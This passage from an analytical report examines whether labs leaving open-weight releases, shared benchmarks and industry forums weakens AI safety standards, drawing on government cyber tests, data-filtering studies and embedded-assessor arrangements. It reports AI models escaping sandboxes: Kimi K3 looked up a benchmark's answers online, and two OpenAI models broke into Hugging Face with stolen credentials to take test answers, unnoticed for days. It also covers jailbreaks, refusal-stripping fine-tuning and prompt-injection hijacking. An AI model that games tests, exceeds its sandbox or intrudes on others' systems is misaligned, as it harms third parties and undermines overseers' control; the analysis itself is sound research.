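Market share matters for ordinary users, who mostly use models without modifying them, but much less for deliberate misuse. An attacker can choose the most capable model on the hub, however few other people use it, and remove its safeguards, so this kind of harm depends more on the most capable model available than on the average one. A careful developer can't make that model any weaker by adding another to the hub, and may even add a stronger one.

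### What government tests found

Much of the public evidence on open-weight models comes from CAISI and its British counterpart, the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI). In CAISI's November 2025 tests, the open-weight model Kimi K2 Thinking solved 50.5% of the tasks on CVE-Bench, which uses real flaws in web applications. OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss solved 42.2%, and its closed GPT-5 solved 65.6%. On Cybench, the set of hacking challenges that Anthropic also used, Kimi solved 40% and gpt-oss 49.5%. CAISI also found that Kimi's political censorship was heavy in Chinese and light in English, but it did not report whether the model refused harmful requests, so these results provide no baseline for judging whether safeguards got worse in 2026.

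In July 2026 CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) did test safeguards, with mixed results:

- The model refused most of 30 requests for help with hacking that openly stated a malicious purpose, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting around refusals.
- It never refused in ten longer tasks that asked it to build attacks on software flaws without stating a malicious purpose.
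- It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than American ones.
- None of 31 publicly known attacks succeeded in hijacking it, meaning in tricking it into working for someone other than its user through text planted in emails or documents. It also withstood new attacks for longer than other open-weight models, though not for as long as closed American ones.

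Protection against hijacking mainly benefits the model's own users, so Z.ai had a commercial reason to get it right. GLM-5.2 did worse than its American rivals on the biology refusals, which protect people who may never use the model. This fits the idea that developers invest first in the safety their customers notice, although one model isn't enough to establish it.

The comparison with American models is also somewhat uneven. CAISI ran GLM-5.2 on its own servers, as any downloader could, but tested the closed models with their developers' outer filters in place. Some of the difference in refusals therefore comes from how the models were released, and Z.ai could not have removed that part through more careful training. CAISI called its safeguard results a lower bound on how easily people could misuse GLM-5.2, because it did not test a version with the refusals stripped out.

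Moonshot released Kimi K3 a month after GLM-5.2, and the two governments tested it together. Their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) used ExploitBench, a set of 41 recent flaws in the part of Chrome that runs web pages' code. Models earn credit for each stage of an attack they complete. Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%. Kimi K3 never reached the most serious stage, in which the model can run any code it chooses. The strongest closed models reached that stage on about 20 of the 41 flaws.

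The testers also had the models attempt a simulated break-in to a company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. On average, GLM-5.2 reached step 11, Kimi K3 step 17 and the strongest American models step 28.5. Kimi finished the task in one of ten tries, and its safeguards did not stop it from attempting any of this. The network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in, so the result applies only to small, weakly defended systems.

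Moonshot attached a restrictive licence to Kimi K3's weights, according to *Kimi K3 weights are open (with an asterisk)*. A licence can bind companies that have lawyers and assets, but it will do little to deter criminals.

### How much time holding back buys

When closed developers hold back a capable model, they delay when anyone can download something similar. The length of the delay depends on how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones. In 2024 the research group Epoch AI estimated the general lag at 5 to 22 months, as Özcan and colleagues report, and UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* later put it at 4 to 8 months.

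UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the hacking abilities of the two leading open-weight models of mid-2026, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, with those of older closed models. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 did about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier. On the simulated company network, it matched a closed model from almost seven months earlier. The institute had measured a lag of six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025, so defenders now have a few months less to prepare. It thinks it may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models because it made no special effort to improve their performance. A full attempt on the network cost about $85 with the closed models, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro.

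UK AISI warned that these figures did not predict whether open-weight models would match the large jump in hacking ability that closed models made in April 2026. GLM-5.3 seems to have come close by early September, a lag of about five months. Blanco (2026) reports in *GLM-5.3* that the model built working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts, compared with 56 for Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that those organisations used Mythos Preview to find more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software. Attackers would presumably have found some of them first if Anthropic had released the weights in April.

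Fasano and colleagues work for Anthropic, which competes with Z.ai. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but never worked against Claude models with their safeguards on. If Fasano and colleagues are right, Z.ai's conduct fell well short of the risk framework it helped to write. The figures don't show that Z.ai became less careful between GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, because Anthropic and CAISI used different tests.

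So far the damage is hard to see. Blanco reports that Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, pointed out in October that nobody had publicly tied a serious attack to GLM-5.3 more than a month after its release. This is weak evidence against the most alarming predictions, because investigators can rarely tell which model an attacker ran on a private machine, and a month is little time for someone to plan a serious attack and for others to discover it.

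### Moonshot removes hacking data

The clearest sign that developers who remained could also become more careful came from Moonshot. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, Kimi K3.1 Pro is Kimi K3 with much more training. During this training, Moonshot noticed that the model kept getting better at exploiting software flaws. *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) explains that the company traced the improvement to security material in its general training data and security tasks among its practice problems. Moonshot removed both and kept the ordinary coding tasks.

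Moonshot then compared the released model with a version trained without the cuts. The test used recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux operating system, with three attempts at each.

| Model | Tasks solved in Moonshot's test |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro without the cuts | 90.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro as released | 81.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% |

The cuts doubled the share of tasks the model failed, from 9.5% to 19%. But without the cuts, the extra training would have raised the score 57.2 points above Kimi K3's, and the cuts removed only 9.5 of those points, about a sixth. So the released model is still far better at hacking than its predecessor.

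*Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) also reported the DeepSeek figure, which makes the result look both better and worse. The cuts kept Moonshot from releasing a stronger hacking model than DeepSeek's open-weight one, but an attacker who wants the few extra points can use DeepSeek's model instead. When one developer filters, it avoids raising the highest level of danger among open-weight models, but lowering that level would require every leading open-weight developer to filter.

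AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) also quotes Moonshot as aiming not to publish weights that would "extend the absolute frontier of cyber capability". The company said K3.1 Pro was still behind closed models that had been public for at least three months. Under such a rule, closed developers indirectly set the limit on Moonshot's releases. When one of them releases a stronger hacking model, Moonshot may release a stronger one too, and if the closed developer delays, Moonshot has to wait as well. A developer outside the hub may therefore affect standards inside it, as long as Moonshot keeps to its rule and measures honestly.

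### What a careful developer adds when it takes part

A developer that tests an open-weight model only as released learns little about what an attacker could turn it into. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tried to make the model as dangerous as it could. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests, which assumed an attacker with strong technical skills and a computing budget of over a million dollars, but without the means to train a comparable model from scratch. OpenAI trained one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, then trained further versions to be as good as possible at biology or hacking.

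The biology version improved much, partly because it no longer refused to answer. It scored slightly higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of OpenAI's four biology tests and lower on the other three. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" risk threshold, the point at which a model could meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. In tests with SecureBio, a nonprofit that works on biological risks, the biology version did about as well as o3 on average and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1.

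The extra training hardly improved the model's hacking ability. Every version of gpt-oss scored below o3, and none of the models completed a simulated network attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve three quarters of the professional-level challenges. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's internal safety advisers concluded that gpt-oss did not reach the "High" threshold in either field.

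Wallace and colleagues also asked whether gpt-oss added any danger beyond that of the models people could already download. On most biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. The researchers had not trained these other models to be dangerous, so the models could probably do more harm in the worst case than their scores suggested. That would make the danger gpt-oss added smaller still.

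For hacking, OpenAI compared gpt-oss only with o3. CAISI's later figures suggest that gpt-oss's lead over other open-weight models was larger in this area. On Cybench, gpt-oss solved 49.5% of the tasks, compared with 35.5% for the strongest DeepSeek model then available. Some other open-weight model may have done better, since CAISI's comparison left out several. Still, it is quite possible that a more careful developer's return to releasing open weights made models with greater hacking ability available to anyone. This was probably harmless given what models could do in 2025.

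Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a weakness in comparing each release with the previous best. If every new open-weight model beats the last by 5 points on some dangerous skill, no single release is a large step, but ten releases add 50 points. Moonshot's rule has the same flaw, because closed models keep improving. A developer also needs an absolute limit, like the "High" threshold OpenAI used.

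Careful developers and researchers can also contribute safeguards that still work after someone downloads a model and trains it further. Refusals added to a finished model usually disappear within a few hundred steps of further training. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep a model from learning dangerous information in the first place. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on ordinary text, leaving out documents that contained two or more terms from a list related to biological weapons. Their strictest filter removed 8% to 9% of the documents.

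Filtering left the models with little knowledge of biological threats and did not lower their scores on unrelated tests. This protection withstood 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens (short pieces of text) about the subject, over ten times as much as earlier safeguards had withstood. A more selective version of the filter, which ran a second check on the documents that the list had flagged, used less than 1% of the computing power needed for training. But the models could still use dangerous information if someone gave it to them, for example through a search tool. No defence that O'Brien and colleagues tested held against an attacker who both supplied such information and trained the model further.

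The benefit of filtering seems to depend on what developers remove and why a model needs it.

| Who filtered | What they removed | Measured effect |
|---|---|---|
| O'Brien and colleagues | All documents with two or more listed biology terms | Large and lasting |
| OpenAI, for gpt-oss | About half of several biology datasets | None that Wallace and colleagues could detect |
| Moonshot, for Kimi K3.1 Pro | Security material and tasks in later training | 9.5 points lower in its hacking test |

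A model that sees half of the texts on a subject may still learn most of the facts, which could explain OpenAI's result. Hacking also depends heavily on general programming skill, which Moonshot wanted to keep. O'Brien and colleagues worked with models hundreds of times smaller than Kimi K3, so their result may not hold for the largest models.

### Did other developers copy these methods?

OpenAI said it hoped others would use its worst-case test, but there is little evidence that they have. CAISI noted that when Z.ai released GLM-5.2 ten months later, it published no results of its own for hacking, safeguards or resistance to hijacking. The figures Z.ai did publish covered the model's strengths, such as coding.

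Moonshot's filtering came fourteen months after OpenAI's study and *Deep Ignorance*, and its comparison of the model with and without the cuts resembles the one in *Deep Ignorance*. Moonshot may have learned from them, but there is no public account of this. It had other reasons to act. Kimi K3 had drawn criticism in August for escaping a test environment to look up a benchmark's answers online. In the week before the announcement, China had proposed export controls on AI tools for creating malicious software. Moonshot must have cut the data before those rules appeared, since it still had to train the model, but it could have known that they were coming.

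Open-weight developers didn't need Anthropic or OpenAI to supply the method in *Deep Ignorance*. O'Brien and colleagues, who worked at EleutherAI (a nonprofit that publishes open models), UK AISI and Oxford, released their code and models for anyone to use. When a careful company leaves a hub, a worst-case study like OpenAI's is harder to replace, because it used the company's own training tools and a budget like a well-funded attacker's.

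### What else could explain the pattern

Meta's exit came too late to have put Chinese developers in the lead. At the start of 2026, Interconnects wrote that the most capable open-weight models had been Chinese for over a year, and Meta did not release its closed model, Muse Spark, until April. Strict members of older standards bodies also left after those bodies had changed. The Chinese lead may even have contributed to Meta's exit, since a company gains less from openness once other companies' free models are better than its own.

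Rising ability explains much of the rest. At the end of 2025, no publicly tested model, open or closed, could solve any of the long, demanding hacking tasks in CyScenarioBench. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that closed models solved their first tasks in early 2026 and that Kimi K3 did so a few months later. Poor safeguards on open-weight models do little harm while the models can't hack, but they matter much more once the models can, even if every developer behaves exactly as before.

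Lack of money is another likely cause. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that open models are often less safe than closed ones because testing and safety training need steady funding, which volunteers and poor organisations can't provide. This explanation applies less well to Alibaba or to Z.ai, which the stock market valued at about $65 billion by July 2026. Both companies could pay for safety tests, but they compete with rivals that don't.

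The leading open-weight developers also answer to a different government. At a conference in July 2026, the day after Moonshot released Kimi K3, China's president Xi Jinping called for encouraging open-source AI, The Wire China reported. A Chinese company may care more about such signals than about whether an American competitor posts models on the same hub. CAISI's safeguard comparison can't yet separate the effect of nationality from that of openness, because all the American models it tested were closed and the Chinese ones were open-weight. Adding gpt-oss and Muse Glimmer would help separate the two.

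Closed developers may also influence open-weight models in a way that exit theory doesn't cover. US officials have accused Moonshot of training Kimi K3 on the outputs of Anthropic's models. Anthropic's filters block answers about advanced hacking, so those outputs would include few such answers. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests that this could be why Kimi K3 was weaker at hacking than at other tasks. If so, Anthropic's filters limited the hacking ability of another company's model. But Kimi K3 may instead have had too little of the kind of training that later made K3.1 Pro so much better.

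### The comparison that would settle it

OpenAI stopped releasing open weights before language models were capable enough to pose much danger, and Anthropic never started, so neither case allows a useful comparison of standards before and after an exit. Meta stopped and later resumed, which makes a comparison possible, but its absence lasted only four months. After its return, one developer released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards and another cut hacking data from its training. Both had probably begun work before August, so Meta's return is unlikely to explain either decision.

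A better study would run the same safeguard tests on each developer's successive models. Suppose that open-weight models blocked 60% of harmful requests on average before an exit and 50% after it. If the average for developers present at both dates had fallen only from 60% to 55%, the other 5 points would come from changes in which developers were releasing models. If closed models had fallen by 4 points over the same period, industry-wide pressures could explain most of those developers' 5-point decline, leaving about 1 point for the exit itself.

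The study would also have to compare models of similar ability, and check whether safety declined more among developers that had relied more on the one that left, for example by building on its models. None of the evaluations above did this, but it is still possible because old open-weight models remain available to download. Researchers can give a model from 2024 the same test as one from 2026.

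## Do shared benchmarks lose value when leading labs turn to private tests?

Comparing a 2024 model with a 2026 model on the same test is informative only if neither developer trained its model on the answers, which is hard to guarantee when the test is public. Leading developers have responded by writing private tests and, more recently, by inviting selected outsiders to examine their models from inside the company. Both can produce better evidence about that developer, but they help much less with deciding whose model is safer.

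### What a missing score means

If most developers report results on the same test, researchers can dispute a figure, and a developer with a poor score is expected to explain it. Even a missing score is a warning sign, but it stops being one when strong developers also stop reporting theirs.

Suppose four developers are strong on safety, four are average and two are weak. At first only the weak ones publish no score, so readers can guess that a missing score means weak safety. Then the strong ones switch to private tests, which leaves the average developers at the top of the table even though they haven't improved. Six developers now have no score, and four of them are strong, so readers can no longer tell which ones are weak.

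How much this matters depends on whether outsiders can tell why a developer stopped reporting results on a shared benchmark. A developer has good reason to drop a test whose answers have leaked into training data, or one so easy that every leading model gets nearly full marks. Some safety tests also contain material that nobody should publish, such as detailed questions about biological weapons. But a developer may also stop because its score was poor or a rival had overtaken it, and publicly give one of these other reasons instead.

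### OpenAI's case against SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a set of 500 real bugs in open-source Python software. A model reads a description of the bug and writes a fix, and hidden tests check whether the fix works. OpenAI published the set in 2024, after three experts reviewed each of 1,699 candidate problems. Developers routinely quoted their scores on it when they released a model. In February 2026, OpenAI announced in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* that it had stopped reporting scores on the benchmark, and urged other developers to stop too.

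The best score on the benchmark had risen slowly, from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were caused by the models or by flaws in the test. At least six engineers examined each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved reliably in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of these problems. Some tests rejected any fix that didn't use a particular function name, even though the problem description never mentioned it. Others checked for features that the description hadn't asked for.

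That makes about 82 flawed problems, or 16.4% of the set. If nobody could solve those honestly, a perfect programmer would score 83.6%, less than three points above the best model. Yet GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible. Those solutions added 6.2 points to its score, about as much as the previous six months of progress.

Memorisation probably explains some of this. OpenAI used one model to probe three others, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, for memorised test content. All three could reproduce the original fix or the exact wording of some problems. Google's model needed only a problem's identification code.

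OpenAI has a commercial interest in which tests people take seriously, but it appears to have withdrawn for good reasons. It published evidence against its own models as well as its rivals', and recommended another public test, SWE-bench Pro, where it had found less leakage. Like Hirschman's official who resigns, it said publicly what was wrong when it left. The test it abandoned had already lost much of its value, just as the Kimberley Process had disappointed Global Witness before the group resigned.

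OpenAI also said it would invest in privately written tests, in which experts set the tasks and trained reviewers mark the responses. Keeping the tests private protects the answers from leaking, but outsiders have to trust whoever wrote and marked the tests.

### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

A live contest is less exposed to leaked answers, because visitors keep asking new questions. But in Chatbot Arena, the voting contest that LMArena runs, developers can keep their worse results private. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) studied 2 million of the contest's head-to-head votes, covering 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. It found that some developers had tested many unreleased versions of a model under false names and published only the score they preferred. Meta tested 27 versions shortly before it released Llama 4. Google tested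 10 in early 2025, and academic groups tested none.

Picking the best of several results raises a score even if all the versions are equally good. If voting gives each version's score a random error with a standard deviation of 10 points, the better of two scores will be 5.6 points too high on average, the best of ten about 15 and the best of 27 about 20. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them.

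LMArena disputed much of this in LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*:

- Any developer may test as many versions as LMArena has capacity for, under a policy it published in March 2024.
- The scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error, so the gap could be chance.
- Testing 50 versions adds only about 11 points after 3,000 votes, and the advantage disappears as new votes arrive.

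The second point is true, but a developer who chooses the best of many results is exploiting chance. The third is a stronger reply. In one simulation, Singh and colleagues found that testing ten versions and choosing the best raised the score by about 100 points, but that figure depends on how much they assumed the versions differed. If the versions do differ, part of the gain comes from releasing a better model, which a good test should encourage. LMArena's estimate is more plausible for the gain from luck alone.

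Visitors' questions are useful training material, and despite an apparent dispute, the two sides nearly agree on the share that open models receive. LMArena said open models received 40.9% of the votes and accused its critics of reporting only 8.8%. Singh and colleagues actually gave 8.9% for fully open-source models and a further 29.7% for open-weight ones, a total of 38.6%. OpenAI and Google together received 39.6%, slightly more than 124 open models combined.

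When Singh and colleagues trained a model mostly on Arena data, its win rate on ArenaHard, a fixed set of questions similar to the Arena's, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. The model improved little on other tasks. LMArena objected that ArenaHard has only 500 questions and uses an AI judge, so the gain may not carry over to the Arena itself. If it does, a model can climb the Arena ranking without improving much at other tasks.

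Many of the study's contributors work at Cohere, whose models compete on LMArena, and their experience there prompted the research. LMArena pointed out that it had tested nine unreleased Cohere models in 2025. It also promised to mark retired models clearly and, if a developer tested more than ten versions, to label the score provisional until 2,000 fresh votes arrive. Those votes would remove most of the luck from the score but wouldn't reveal the unpublished results, which Singh and colleagues wanted LMArena to disclose.

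A lab can damage a benchmark more by staying and publishing results selectively than by leaving. If Meta had left the contest altogether, the ranking would have covered fewer models but remained fair to the others.

### Safety never had a common test to the same extent

SWE-bench Verified and Chatbot Arena mostly measure ability. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Safety* (2024) observed that developers reported ability in fairly standard ways but had no standard way of reporting safety. The gap was still wide a year later, when *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 of 13 developers published tests of what their models could do, but only four had tested for risks before release and published the results with the model. A good ability score helps sell a model, while a published risk might help someone sue the developer. Leaving out safety scores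 is therefore so common that it doesn't embarrass developers.

MLCommons, an industry consortium, has tried to supply a common safety test, AILuminate. The consortium's *What is the AILuminate benchmark?* describes 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 hidden prompts for the official test. Hiding half the prompts makes it harder to train on the answers and keeps some hazardous material out of circulation, while the published grades still let anyone compare models.

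The grades run from Poor to Excellent. According to SiliconANGLE (2024), a model earns Excellent if at least 99.9% of its answers are safe, which allows up to 12 harmful answers to 12,000 prompts. It gets Poor only if it gives harmful answers at least three times as often as a reference model, which MLCommons based on two small open models that had done well.

MLCommons has published grades for English and French and is still developing tests in Chinese and Hindi. The missing Chinese test matters because an English grade may be a poor guide to how a model behaves in Chinese, as Kimi K2 Thinking's uneven censorship suggests. MLCommons also has a draft test of how much less safe a model becomes when users try to trick it.

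### Did developers become less open?

Wan and colleagues' index scores developers on 100 questions about what they disclose. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025, but much else changed too. The researchers wrote 55 new questions, kept only nine unchanged, and often set a stricter standard. They also scored Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI for the first time. Seven companies submitted reports about themselves, down from 14 in 2024.

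The addition of new companies can't explain the whole fall, because six companies that appeared in both editions lost an average of 15.5 points. Their losses ranged from 2 points for Amazon to 37 for Mistral, with Anthropic losing 5 and Meta 29. The harder questions must account for some of this, although IBM still scored 95, the highest result in the index's history. The clearest evidence of changed conduct is that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before. AI21 Labs, for example, gave figures for computing power and energy use in 2024 but not in 2025.

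Anthropic, a safety-focused organisation, was one of the companies that supplied a report in 2024 but not in 2025. It lost little by stopping, because the researchers compiled a report for it from public documents, as they did for five other companies, including DeepSeek and xAI. One advantage of this kind of comparison is that a developer can refuse to help and still receive a grade. Since all the companies received the request at about the same time, it's hard to say whether one refusal encouraged another.

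Public comparison may still put some pressure on companies. All five Frontier Model Forum members in the index ranked in the middle. Wan and colleagues suggest that large companies want to avoid the bottom but see little reward in reaching the top. If so, a public ranking can prevent the worst secrecy without producing much openness.

Of the five developers whose main model was open-weight, two (IBM and AI21 Labs) published risk tests at release, compared with two of the eight closed developers. But the three that did not, Alibaba, DeepSeek and Meta, make the models people download most.

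It is not known whether that share has changed, because the earlier editions used different questions about risk. Evidence from later releases is mixed, since OpenAI and Moonshot published risk results for their open-weight models and Z.ai did not.

### Letting outsiders in

In August 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic each ran their own safety tests on the other's models and published the results. Anthropic used long, high-stakes simulated conversations, which can reveal behaviour that ordinary pre-release testing misses. VentureBeat reported that OpenAI's o3 was better aligned than a Claude model, meaning it behaved more as its developers and users would want. Anthropic helped publish a comparison that favoured its rival, which makes the result more credible than a company's report on itself, though the exercise covered only two developers.

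In early 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, extended this approach to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It used the same procedure for all four and had access to their most capable internal models and the models' unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, except where noted, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. A common procedure lets evaluators compare companies as well as study each one closely, but only those that agree to take part.

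Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff had begun working inside the company with access much like an employee's. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as its assessors. Сизов (2026) reports the terms at Anthropic in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out the terms of its six-week project.

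| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, office space and roughly the tools that Anthropic's own risk teams use | A handful of models, selected safety tests and records of earlier runs |
| Who controls the report | METR, and Anthropic has no veto | Transluce, after OpenAI has seen it |
| What the company can have removed | Narrow categories fixed in advance, such as customer data, confidential legal matters and model designs | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
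| What the assessor can't publish at all | Nothing beyond those categories | Results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| What the assessor may say about removals | What kind they were and whether they were justified | Whether they meaningfully affected its conclusions |

OpenAI's terms leave it much more room to object, because "non-public information" could cover almost anything an assessor learns inside a company. In return, Transluce may publish which access requests OpenAI turned down, and will give the complete report to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a longer project, with six people at OpenAI for four months, and says they may publicly explain the limits on their work.

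OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September to match Anthropic's offer of employee-level access. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that their access fell short of the promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also called the project much more restrictive than Altman had suggested, and Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

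Even so, a private arrangement at one company seems to have led a competitor to become somewhat more open, which is the opposite of what exit theory predicts. However, the White House had also persuaded AI companies to promise to work with outside auditors or evaluators. There is no sign yet of similar arrangements at the main Chinese open-weight developers.

Payment is a further difficulty, because an assessor that hopes for another contract has a reason to be lenient. Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although Stanciuc (2026) noted in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic itself thought pooled or government funding would be better. Transluce is taking no money from OpenAI apart from the cost of computing and facilities.

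### Depth or comparison

The best argument for embedded assessors is that benchmarks test a model too late. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Benchmarks also can't check whether a company monitors all the models it uses internally, or what staff do when a monitor raises an alarm. For these risks, private access is the only serious option. Unfortunately, Transluce can't publish what it finds about OpenAI's internal models, so the public will learn least about the stage Apollo Research considers most dangerous.

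An embedded assessor can read much that no benchmark would show. For an earlier review of an Anthropic risk report, METR received five passages that the public version left out, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. But a customer cannot learn from any of this how Claude compares with Qwen. Outside teams use their own methods when they test OpenAI's models, the company says, so even two reports on the same company may not be comparable. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said of METR's work at Anthropic that repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

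Private assessment can make the more open developer look worse. If one developer admits outside assessors and another does not, the assessors will publish faults only for the first. Customers who compare the two may then prefer the second, even though they know less about it.

Shared tests are better than private ones at covering developers that would never invite an assessor. Anyone can test an open-weight model without permission, so its developer can't avoid comparison even if Anthropic or OpenAI has moved to private tests, as long as someone maintains a good public test.

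That upkeep is expensive. Selecting the problems for SWE-bench Verified took about 5,100 expert reviews, and finding its remaining faults took at least 828 more. A university group would struggle to pay for that, and a leading lab that works only on private tests has less reason to. Losing the lab's money and engineers may matter more than losing its score, because others may then go on using a broken test for longer.

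## Do industry forums set weaker rules when leading safety-minded labs stay outside?

A lab that gives up on a benchmark withdraws money and engineers, while one that stays out of an industry forum loses its say in the rules but also isn't bound by them. In 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Google stayed out of the largest new forum on AI security, and the companies that joined drafted fairly strict rules for reporting accidents. The main weakness of those rules is that they don't cover the labs whose accidents prompted them.

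### A protest exit from the Partnership on AI

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and other large technology companies set up the Partnership on AI in 2016. By 2020 it had more than 100 members, over half of them nonprofits and civic or human rights groups. One of these, the digital rights group Access Now, resigned in October 2020 after about a year. According to VentureBeat, it complained that the role of campaign groups was shrinking and that the Partnership had not changed how its corporate members behaved. Access Now also wanted a ban on facial recognition for mass surveillance. The Partnership had published educational material on facial recognition but took no position on its use, and Amazon and Microsoft both sold the technology.

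The Partnership's director, Terah Lyons, replied that changing an industry takes time. She pointed to companies' participation in a contest to detect faked videos, and said the Partnership's work on fairness had influenced some members, whom she declined to name. In 2023 the Partnership published guidance on AI-generated media and on releasing large models, but it could not enforce either.

Access Now's departure probably made little difference to this. The Partnership had avoided taking a position on facial recognition while Access Now was still a member, and other critics remained. The American Civil Liberties Union, Amnesty International and the EFF, all members in 2020, had led or supported bans on the technology. Amazon and Microsoft suspended sales of facial recognition to US police that June, but during mass protests and without any recommendation from the Partnership.

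### What six developers tell one another

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google belong to the Frontier Model Forum, so its record gives some idea of what a forum does when careful labs are members. The other members are Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. Nvidia, xAI, Mistral and the Chinese developers do not belong to it.

Their March 2025 agreement covers warnings about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities, such as the ability to help develop biological weapons. Recipients may use the information only for safety and security, according to the Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026). If OpenAI tells Anthropic about a trick that makes a model ignore its safeguards, Anthropic can use it to test and protect Claude, but not to improve its products in other ways.

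The members chose this narrow scope because they expected a broader agreement to bury useful warnings under trivial ones, and feared that companies would stop sharing if doing so exposed them to lawsuits or helped their competitors. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Information-Sharing of Frontier AI Threats and Vulnerabilities*, members have exchanged details of security flaws and collections of tricks for getting past safeguards. They have also used what they learned to write guidance and test data for requests that could serve harmless or harmful purposes.

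The agreement is voluntary, and the Forum's published descriptions of it mention no deadlines or penalties. The Forum says sharing has led to concrete safety improvements, but outsiders can't check this because the exchange is confidential. So even with the three best-graded labs as members, the Forum has produced cooperation but no enforceable rules.

Developers outside the Forum don't receive these warnings. In February 2026 the Forum planned to try sharing them with other leading developers, and in May it was still working on this. Until it shares them, a trick that Forum members have already learned to block may keep working against other developers' models.

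### The breach and the open-weights letter

The Hugging Face break-in, which OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026, began during an internal test of two models' hacking skills. SiliconANGLE's *Open Secure AI Alliance proposes SAFE guidelines as membership tops 120* (2026) reports that the models used stolen login details and previously unknown software flaws to take the test's answers from Hugging Face's servers. OpenAI's staff had not directed the attack and did not notice it for several days.

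Hugging Face tried to investigate the attack with closed models, which refused to help because they couldn't distinguish a defender from an attacker. NVIDIA reported that Hugging Face then ran Z.ai's open-weight model GLM-5.2 on its own machines and used it to analyse more than 17,000 actions and contain the intrusion. CAISI's testers had worried that GLM-5.2 never refused their longer hacking tasks, but that permissiveness made it useful to Hugging Face. Closed developers can approve trusted defenders in advance, as Anthropic does through Project Glasswing, but this doesn't help a victim that hasn't been approved when an attack begins.

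The day before OpenAI disclosed the breach, Axios reported that the Trump administration was considering a ban on leading Chinese models, according to Perrigo (2026) in *The OpenAI Hack Is Fueling a New Fight Over Open-Source AI*. On Friday 24 July, 25 companies published the open-weights letter, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", which urged the government not to ban open-weight models. SpaceX, OpenAI and Google signed over the weekend.

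The Open Secure AI Alliance, launched by Nvidia, asked policymakers in its founding statement to treat open models as defensive assets and warned against blanket restrictions on them. A company that joined to share tools therefore also took a side in a political dispute. This could explain why Anthropic stayed out, but not why OpenAI and Google did, since both had just signed a letter with much the same message.

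The alliance also lacks most of the developers whose open-weight models people download. Mistral is a member, but NVIDIA's list of partners does not include Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot or Z.ai. Z.ai is missing even though the alliance's founders cited the part its GLM-5.2 model played in the Hugging Face investigation as the reason defenders need open models.

### Anthropic's reasons and its critics

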